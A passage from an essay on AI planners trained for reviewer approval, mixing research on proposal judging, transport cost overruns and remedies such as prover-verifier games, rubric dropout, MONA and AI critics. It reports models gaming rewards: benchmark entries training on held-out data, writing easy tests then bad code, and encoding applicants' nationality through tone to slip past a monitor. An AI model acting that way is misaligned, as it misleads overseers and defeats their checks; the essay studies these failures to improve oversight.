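The best model, Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. Models have therefore become much better at choosing experiments since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its ideas in 2024, at least on problems like these.

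*TasteVal* uses problems chosen partly because their results come quickly and are easy to check. A planner that makes a bad guess can find out the next day and try something else, whereas the council in the flooded valley builds one scheme and waits years for a storm to test it. *TasteVal* therefore gives good evidence that current models can plan, but very little about how they plan when approval is the only feedback. Scoring by results also has problems, since some submissions broke the rules, most often by training on data set aside for checking. An automated auditor found no such cheating in the final submissions of the newest models.

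### How well people judge proposals

Approval can be a good guide to results only if reviewers agree about which plans are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they agree about proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them.

Before discussing the proposals, two researchers preferred the same one only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68 percent for judgements made with strong reported confidence, but stayed close to chance for the rest.

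In 23 percent of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or whether a technique would work. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to things like importance and novelty, and in 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal.

Agreement of 53 percent sounds like pure noise, but training could still learn something from it. Suppose a large panel would favour one proposal in each pair, and each researcher independently sides with the panel with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

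q² + (1 − q)²

If this is 53 percent, q is about 62 percent. One researcher's opinion would be worth little, but after thousands of comparisons a model could learn the panel's preferences quite accurately, and it would learn the panel's blind spots just as accurately.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The other models did no better than chance. Each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which models judge proposals best.

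In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been allowed to talk to each other. One of the people behind the test agreed that a fairer claim would be that the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. But a busy official may spend even less time on most plans.

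The models' mistakes matter because models often act as graders in training. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it best. Fable 5 was right about 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Training with such a grader could reward a planner for repeating what the user had asked for.

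The right answers in this test are what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals. A model that predicted those preferences perfectly might still be no better than anyone else at predicting which proposals would work.

### Railways that look cheap on paper

Human planners have competed for approval for much longer than AI systems, and governments have kept records of how their projects turned out. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. After allowing for inflation, the average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. Almost nine projects out of ten cost more than estimated.

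They later found that new railways also carried only about half as many passengers as forecast. If planners expected a railway to cost £100 million and carry 10 million passengers a year, they would be expecting to invest £10 per annual passenger. With the average errors in both cost and passenger numbers, the real figure would be nearly £30.

Flyvbjerg thinks many of the people who make these forecasts know they are wrong. He argues that if the errors were honest, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they would have improved as planners learned from earlier projects, but they hadn't in 70 years. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009), he argues that cities and regions compete for limited national funds, so the projects with the most understated costs and the most exaggerated benefits look best on paper and get built.

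In *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls: Deception or Selection?* (2013), Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau point out that a government choosing projects by their forecasts will tend to choose those whose forecasts happen to be too favourable, so approved projects can overrun even if nobody lies. Suppose 100 railways would each cost £100 million, and honest planners estimate each cost with a typical error of £20 million in either direction. If the government builds the ten that look cheapest, their estimates will average about £65 million, but they will cost £100 million each, an average overrun of more than 50 percent. If it builds the 90 that look cheapest, the average overrun will be only about 4 percent.

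Flyvbjerg's observation that errors mostly go in one direction doesn't prove deception, because selection can produce the same pattern. That pattern would continue for 70 years if governments never corrected for it. The two explanations make somewhat different predictions. If selection is the only cause, overruns should nearly disappear when a government builds almost everything that planners propose, and rejected projects should have estimates that are too high.

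In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that an estimate made before the design is finished isn't a fair baseline for measuring cost overruns, because governments often add stations or change the route later. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the building contract. Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied that the decision to build is the right starting point, because that is when people rely on the estimate. I think Flyvbjerg's group is right for judging whether approval leads to good results, but a railway that costs more because the government added stations hasn't failed in the same way as one whose planners hid the cost.

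There is some direct evidence that planners knew their estimates were too low. Flyvbjerg quotes one who said that planners often know the real costs, and that a high figure would reduce the chance of national funding. Martin Wachs, who studied American transport planning, interviewed forecasters who had come under pressure to produce more convenient numbers. Interviews can show that planners deliberately understate costs, but not how much of a 45 percent overrun this explains.

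These planners misreported costs and passenger numbers, which are easy to measure once the railway is open. In that respect they are more like the officials who exaggerated harvests in the Great Leap Forward than like a clinic planner who leaves out a receptionist.

### Information that head office can't check

The economist Jeremy Stein came closer to the receptionist's case in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002). He distinguishes hard information, such as a company's audited accounts, from soft information, such as a banker's impression that the owner is honest. The banker's superiors can check the accounts she passes on, but they can't verify her impression, because a banker who had never met the owner could also write that he is honest.

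In Stein's model, a manager decides how much effort to put into investigating an investment. If she also decides where the money goes, the effort is useful because she can act on what she learns. If head office decides and her information is soft, head office may move the money elsewhere regardless of what she found, so she puts less effort into investigating. With hard information, a hierarchy can make her work harder than she would if she made the decision herself, because strong figures may win more money for her branch.

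A hierarchy can lack soft information even when nobody hides it, because nobody had enough reason to collect it. A language model learns about epidemics and flood drainage before anyone trains it for approval, so that knowledge doesn't depend on an incentive. But many planners now do research before they write. A planner with an hour to prepare could read three years of accounts for the clinics or the receptionist's notes. If the accounts improve its score and the notes don't, training will teach it to read the accounts.

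José Liberti and Atif Mian tested part of this in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (2009), using the loan files of a large multinational bank in Argentina. The files contained both objective information about a company and the subjective assessments of the person who had dealt with it. The bank's rules sent some applications to more senior people for approval. The further the approver ranked above the person who had collected the information, the less the loan size depended on the subjective assessments and the more it depended on the objective information.

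Liberti and Mian used the bank's thresholds for moving an application up a level, and found the same shift among companies whose applications moved up. This helps rule out the explanation that senior people simply handled different kinds of companies. Physical distance between the two people increased the shift, and experience of working together reduced it.

The approvers could read the subjective assessments in the file but gave them less weight. The argument about AI planners depends on reviewers doing roughly the same with claims they can't check. The approvers may have been right, because a banker who wants her loan approved has a reason to describe the owner as honest.

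In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (2015), Jun Qian, Philip Strahan and Zhishu Yang studied a reform in China that made individual bankers more accountable for their lending. After the reform, the bank's own risk ratings better predicted which loans would go bad. The ratings were also more informative when the loan officer and the branch president had worked together for longer. A reviewer who works with the same AI planner for years and sees how its plans turn out might benefit similarly, provided that the developer doesn't replace the planner every few months.

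### Grant proposals written with AI

Grant applications are plans that AI already helps write, and researchers can study both whether they win approval and what results follow. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026), Yifan Qian and colleagues combined confidential applications from two large American universities with public records of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated from the wording how much of each text a language model had written.

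Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more AI writing were more similar to work that the same agency had recently funded. At NIH, these proposals were also more likely to win a grant, and the funded projects produced more papers, though the extra papers weren't among the most highly cited. At NSF, they found no comparable link between AI writing and either approval or output.

The NIH result counts against the idea that help with winning approval must lead to worse work. But researchers who use AI to write applications may also use it to write papers, or may have been more productive to begin with, and the study can't separate these explanations. The number of papers is also a very legible measure in Scott's sense. At NIH, ordinary papers increased but outstanding ones did not, which is what we would expect if AI makes proposals safer and more conventional.

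### Who knew what was missing

An AI planner that knows about the isolation rooms and leaves them out is different from one that never thought of them. Among all these cases, only a few involve an author who clearly knew what the reviewer wasn't seeing:

| Case | Did the author know? | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| AI research ideas | Nobody tested this | Weaknesses appeared when people did the work |
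| Transport forecasts | Some planners say they did | They reported more attractive figures |
| The manager in Stein's model | No | She had no reason to collect it |
| Argentine loan files | Yes | It was in the file, but senior approvers gave it less weight |
| AI-assisted grant proposals | Nobody tested this | Unknown |

Researchers also know things that their papers leave out. Li and Chen point out that a paper usually presents the final idea and omits the attempts that failed, so a reader can't tell which tempting alternatives the researchers have already ruled out. Here the omission is mostly due to custom and limited space, and the final idea may be better because of what the researchers learned from those attempts.

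The transport planners are therefore the best-documented example of people who knew something important, left it out and won approval, but they had the kind of motive that the argument about AI planners tries not to assume. By contrast, the experiment with 43 research ideas compares approval with results and involves an AI system, but we don't know whether the model was aware of the problems that people later found.

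Si and colleagues have released their data, so it would be fairly easy to test whether the model could have predicted the problems reviewers found in the finished projects. A researcher could show the original model each of its 24 ideas, ask what was most likely to go wrong, and compare its answers with the reviewers' complaints. If the model could name the missing comparison or the unaffordable survey in most of the cases where reviewers complained about one, it had the knowledge but didn't use it when writing the ideas. The test would need to use the same model, or one of about the same age, because newer models may have been trained on the published reviews.

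## Ways to make plans checkable without making them worse

Suppose the health authority still wants to use an AI planner for its three clinics. One remedy might recover a reason the planner left out of the description, such as why the plan keeps the smallest building. Another might stop the planner from dropping that building, and a third might stop training from erasing what the planner knows about epidemics. Few remedies do more than one of these. Researchers have tested most of them on mathematics, code or medical answers, so we have to guess how well they would work on plans.

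### Training a model to be checkable

A model's explanations can get worse as its answers become more accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways in one answer, and later its text became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and made more mistakes than they did with solutions written before the training.

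The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and a much larger prover writes solutions in a role assigned at random. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong ones when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes solutions from earlier rounds, then repeat the game.

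The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were right much more often than the original model's and as easy to check. People also seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

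The helpful prover was still right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained solely to answer correctly. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated this gap, called the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it.

The game failed when the verifier was far too small, and also when it was as large as the prover. It may have failed in the second case because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model very like itself. This raises a slight concern about the research planner described earlier, which learned from a frozen copy of itself.

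In another version, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, which is close to approval training. The researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on the results. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that low against later verifiers, and against some of the larger ones it never did during the training run. But in the same flawed pilot, people became no better at judging the solutions.

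Both versions need problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, and there is no answer key for something like a clinic merger. The method also influences the answer, not just the explanation, so a planner might choose a worse plan because it was easier to justify. And it works only where people can put their reasons into words. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face as a case where they can't, and recognising the sound of a jamming sluice gate would be another.

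### Translating a finished answer

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model find the answer and another explain it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only to answer correctly, then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier of a right answer and penalized for convincing it of a wrong one.

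| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of test problems, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the older method is less reliable because Kim and Lee trained the older method's model themselves, and it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which they say could be another main cause of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed only that the text generally became shorter and more structured.

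A translation counts as faithful here if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even by a different route. This is fine in mathematics, since a sound proof is a good reason to believe an answer however the solver found it.

A plan has no final answer of this kind. "Merge the clinics at £68 a visit" looks like one, but it fits both the merger that keeps the arrangement with the heart specialist and the merger that ends it. A translator could preserve that sentence, lose the arrangement and still count as perfectly faithful. A suitable test would need:

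1. a full version of each plan, with its actions, conditions and reasons listed before anyone shortens it;
2. readers who see only the translation and predict what the plan would do, for example where the town would put infectious patients;
3. serious faults planted in some of the plans, to see whether readers reject those plans and accept the sound ones;
4. a check that the stated reasons really influenced the planner, by removing a fact from its information and seeing whether the plan changes.

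If readers of the full plans rejected 70 out of 100 faulty plans and readers of the translations rejected 40, the translations would have lost something important, even if every cost and waiting time in them was correct.

A translator can restore a missing reason, but it can't restore a building that the planner has already dropped from the plan. Freezing the planner guarantees that training the translator won't change the plan or erase the planner's knowledge. Developers would lose this protection if they later trained the planner on reviewers' opinions of the translations.

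### Improving the rubric

If every score includes the same criterion, a planner can learn a trick for meeting it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair.

Suppose plan A leads its rivals by 4 points because of one criterion worth 4, while plan B leads by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of dropping out, both plans lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for plan A and only 1 for plan B. The researchers suggest that this extra noise makes tricks aimed at a single criterion slower to learn, although they offer this only as an intuition.

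In one experiment, models were trained on medical and science questions with a weaker grader, and a stronger model graded their answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. When the weaker grader used all its criteria, the largest model's medical score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the weaker grader kept rising to 72 percent. Dropping about half the criteria during training raised the average late-training score from the stronger grader by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The score still declined, but in science it fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave worse late results than dropping none.

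Dropout can't improve the ditches in the flood plan if no criterion mentions them. It might even do some harm if only one criterion does, because the noise that slows the learning of tricks would also slow learning from that criterion.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score can fall while the total rises. They grouped the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. The model met fewer conciseness criteria as training went on. This is more direct evidence of a trade-off than the earlier medical experiment, although any model that adds material will lose conciseness.

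Their first remedy compares answers separately within each dimension, then gives every dimension equal weight, however many criteria it contains. This raised the win rate late in training on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5 percent, and answers at the end of training were about 13 percent shorter. For the clinics, it would stop six criteria about cost from outweighing one about epidemics.

The other remedy is for dimensions that the rubric leaves out. Xia and colleagues took the score from a general model of human preferences, subtracted the part that the rubric scores could predict, and rewarded what was left. If the rubric scores predict 6 for a plan and the preference model gives it 8, the extra 2 points may reflect something people like that the rubric doesn't list. The win rate reached 79.6 percent, compared with 77.1 for training on the preference model alone. They tested this only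 on chat, because suitable preference models for science and medicine weren't readily available. The method also can't recover anything that the people behind the preferences overlooked, which may well include the ditches.

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks. A judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and another model revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. For example, a rubric that only asks for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that says Paris and places it in Asia.

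The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best earlier method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The figure for repaired rubrics fell to 71.7 percent when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers in full. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

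This is probably the most promising of the rubric methods for stopping harmful changes to a plan. If a model wrote a merger plan that scored ten out of ten but left the town with nowhere to isolate patients, a judge with knowledge of epidemics could flag the problem. But none of the models would have information about which patients play down their symptoms on the phone unless somebody had asked the receptionist.

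### Approving each step

Some researchers worry more about systems that influence their own evaluation over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, credits each step with the rewards that come later:

value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with a reviewer's opinion:

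value of a step = reward now + approval

Here approval is the reviewer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests followed by bad code. With MONA, the reward for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests, so it gained nothing by making them easy. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden tests, even though its reviewers had no extra information.

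In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. MONA prevented the hinting, but it returned when the researchers calculated approval from the decisions that followed the summary.

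A plan for the clinics is usually one large step, because the reviewer reads the whole document before deciding. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't help when a single step looks better than it is, so it wouldn't restore a reason or a building that the plan left out.

It also makes the system depend more on what the reviewer can foresee. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder but was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human reviewer would have approved it. Similarly, an accountant who knows nothing about epidemics may think it a blunder to pay £180,000 a year for an empty building.

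*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) formalizes this point. Rewarding steps is guaranteed to preserve the best outcome only if the actions with the highest total step reward are also the ones that lead to that outcome. The guarantee fails even when actions that lead to a worse outcome only tie for the highest reward, as with the two mergers that get the same score although only one keeps the arrangement with the heart specialist.

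A better-informed reviewer would reduce the loss. Farquhar and colleagues suggest reviewers consult a research team or a prediction market before approving a plan. Suppose an epidemiologist estimates a 3 percent chance each year of an epidemic in which the spare rooms would prevent £10 million of harm. The rooms would be worth £300,000 a year, so the reviewer would have a reason to approve the £180,000. But the reviewer would have to trust the forecasters. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling anyone.

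Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. With those future systems, it may be worth losing some brilliant ideas to avoid dangerous ones.

### Learning from outcomes

Developers could instead show reviewers what a plan is likely to do. In *RLHS* (2025), people or models rate advice from an AI consultant after seeing a simulation of what follows. These ratings led to better results for users than immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied. But the researchers warn that a simple simulation may miss the causes and effects in a long process with many stages. For example, a simulation of the town would show the value of the spare rooms only if it included an epidemic.

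Real events can also provide feedback. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models on predictions about events whose outcomes become known later, and reports large improvements in accuracy and in how well the models' confidence matches their success rate. *FutureWorld* (2026) does something similar with 500 new questions a day. These events happen whatever the model predicts, but if a health authority rejects a plan, nobody finds out how it would have gone.

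Rare successes make learning slow even in a simulation. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), models ran a simulated business several times from the same starting point. With basic instructions, the newer of two models beat a reference run only 8.3 percent of the time. At that rate, a group of four independent attempts would contain no success about 71 percent of the time. If the only feedback is success or failure, the model learns nothing from such a group, because no attempt did better than the others. Adding formulas for handling shortages and advice about wholesalers raised the success rate to 37.5 percent, which would cut the share of groups with no success to about 15 percent.

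Real tests are also expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes running every proposed AI experiment as prohibitively costly, and uses a model to predict the results from records of past experiments. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives some evidence that training on real results can make such predictions much more accurate. After training on programs that researchers had run, a model picked the better of two programs 79 percent of the time, up from 55 percent before training. It was right 71 percent of the time when it had seen neither program in training.

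A health authority could try this with records of past mergers. The judge might learn that patients with chronic illnesses tend to leave in the second year, which would give the planner a reason to change the plan. But there are far fewer mergers than computer programs, and merger records rarely show whether a doctor stopped phoning a specialist.

### Questions and critics

Asking the planner what it left out takes almost no effort, but it won't help if training has damaged the planner's knowledge. A reviewer who suspects this could ask the same question of a copy from before approval training, if the developer kept one.

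The reviewer also has to believe what the planner tells her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI system that knows an action is harmful and can ask a person to step in. If the person has no reason to believe the request, she trusts her own first impression and the harm happens anyway. One solution is to limit the planner to, say, two warnings per plan, so that it has to choose them carefully. A reviewer who gets 30 with every plan will soon start skipping them.

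The reviewer could ask a second model to criticise the plan, but models are bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written notes of medical consultations. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then asked models to score both against the transcript. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the faulty note a lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time, depending on how the check was set up. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50.

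Changing the wording or taking a vote among several judges didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. A single prompt that asked for this caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and raised a false alarm on about 6 percent of complete ones. A longer procedure, which checked each fact separately, caught 25 percent with fewer false alarms. Fox and colleagues think a particular fact gives the model something to check, which the question "is anything missing?" doesn't.

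A critic of the merger should therefore start by listing what the three clinics do now, then check whether the plan keeps, moves or ends each item. Unlike the medical judges, who had a transcript, the critic would have no record of the clinics' informal habits, so somebody would have to collect those first.

AI critics can be very good at finding faults in what is written. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments on scientific papers. The AI reviewers' comments were more often correct, significant and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewers. But the AI reviewers repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did, exaggerated minor problems, and had a weak grasp of the customs of particular fields. Such customs are often the unwritten part of a plan. Using five AI critics may also help little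 more than using one if they all overlook the same thing.

The more objections critics produce, the harder it is to decide which are justified, according to *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026). A detailed critique can also narrow what people look at. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The health authority's reviewers would probably do better to write down their own concerns before reading the critic's.

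A second model can also monitor the first while it works. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the best supervising model improved results by a net 29.1 points, and four of the five supervisors rarely raised false alarms. This is encouraging for mistakes that show up during the work, but it gives less reason to expect a critic to notice a missing isolation room before the next epidemic.

Developers should be careful about using questions and critics in training. A planner rewarded for satisfying a critic may learn what the critic misses, as the loan model did with its monitor. Keeping at least one critic out of training would give the authority a more independent check.

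### Scott's advice to planners

Scott ends his book with four rules for planners who accept that they will be wrong about something. They should take small steps, prefer reversible changes, plan for surprises, and plan for human inventiveness. These rules would help even if neither the planner nor the reviewer knew what the plan was missing.

The town could start small by combining the reception desks of two clinics for six months and leaving the third alone. Staff could phone patients who had stopped coming and ask why. If staff measured only costs and waiting times, the trial would just confirm the figures already in the plan. A six-month trial would also miss patients who leave in the second year. And small steps can add up, like the yearly decision not to clear the silt from the culvert, so somebody has to compare the clinics with how they were at the start as well as with how they were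 last month.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this caution. Several overseers, which can be simple rules or small models, rate a proposed action and a default such as doing nothing. The more the two sets of ratings differ, the more the system penalizes the action. Selling the smallest building would incur a large penalty if one overseer takes epidemics into account, but it may look like a minor change if none does.

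Scott quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold's rule that an intelligent tinkerer keeps all the parts. For the town, this means keeping the smallest building until people know how the merger is going. Keeping it for two years would cost £360,000. If replacing it later would cost £3 million, keeping it is worthwhile when the chance of needing it back is above 12 percent. This ignores what the town could earn by selling or renting it. The reviewer only needs to know that the town might want the building back, not why.

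If a rubric gives points for reversibility, planners will learn to write that every change is reversible, whether or not that is true. The reviewer could ask what it would cost to undo the change, how long that would take, and who has the authority to do it.

To plan for surprises, the authority could rent the spare rooms to local groups on condition that it can take them back within a week. To allow for inventiveness, it could set aside 5 percent of appointments, or 3,000 a year, for receptionists to give to patients they think shouldn't wait. The planner wouldn't need to understand how the receptionists choose. Few other remedies protect tacit knowledge without anyone having to describe it.

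Receptionists, doctors and patients should also see the plan before the authority approves it, and they need enough power to delay it. Otherwise the authority can keep only the parts it already liked, as British administrators did with the forestry proposals for colonial India. Objections from staff and patients deserve some scepticism, since a receptionist who might lose her job has a reason to exaggerate what would be lost. Patients who have already stopped coming won't attend a meeting, so somebody would have to contact them.

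More human review doesn't always help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tired reviewers may accept a rationale because it is fluent, and that training on their approvals can reinforce the problem. A reviewer will probably do more good by reading three plans carefully in a morning than by approving 20.

The receptionist may not be able to explain how she knows that a patient is playing something down. A reviewer who spends a morning at her desk could hear some of those calls and then ask what would happen to them after the merger.
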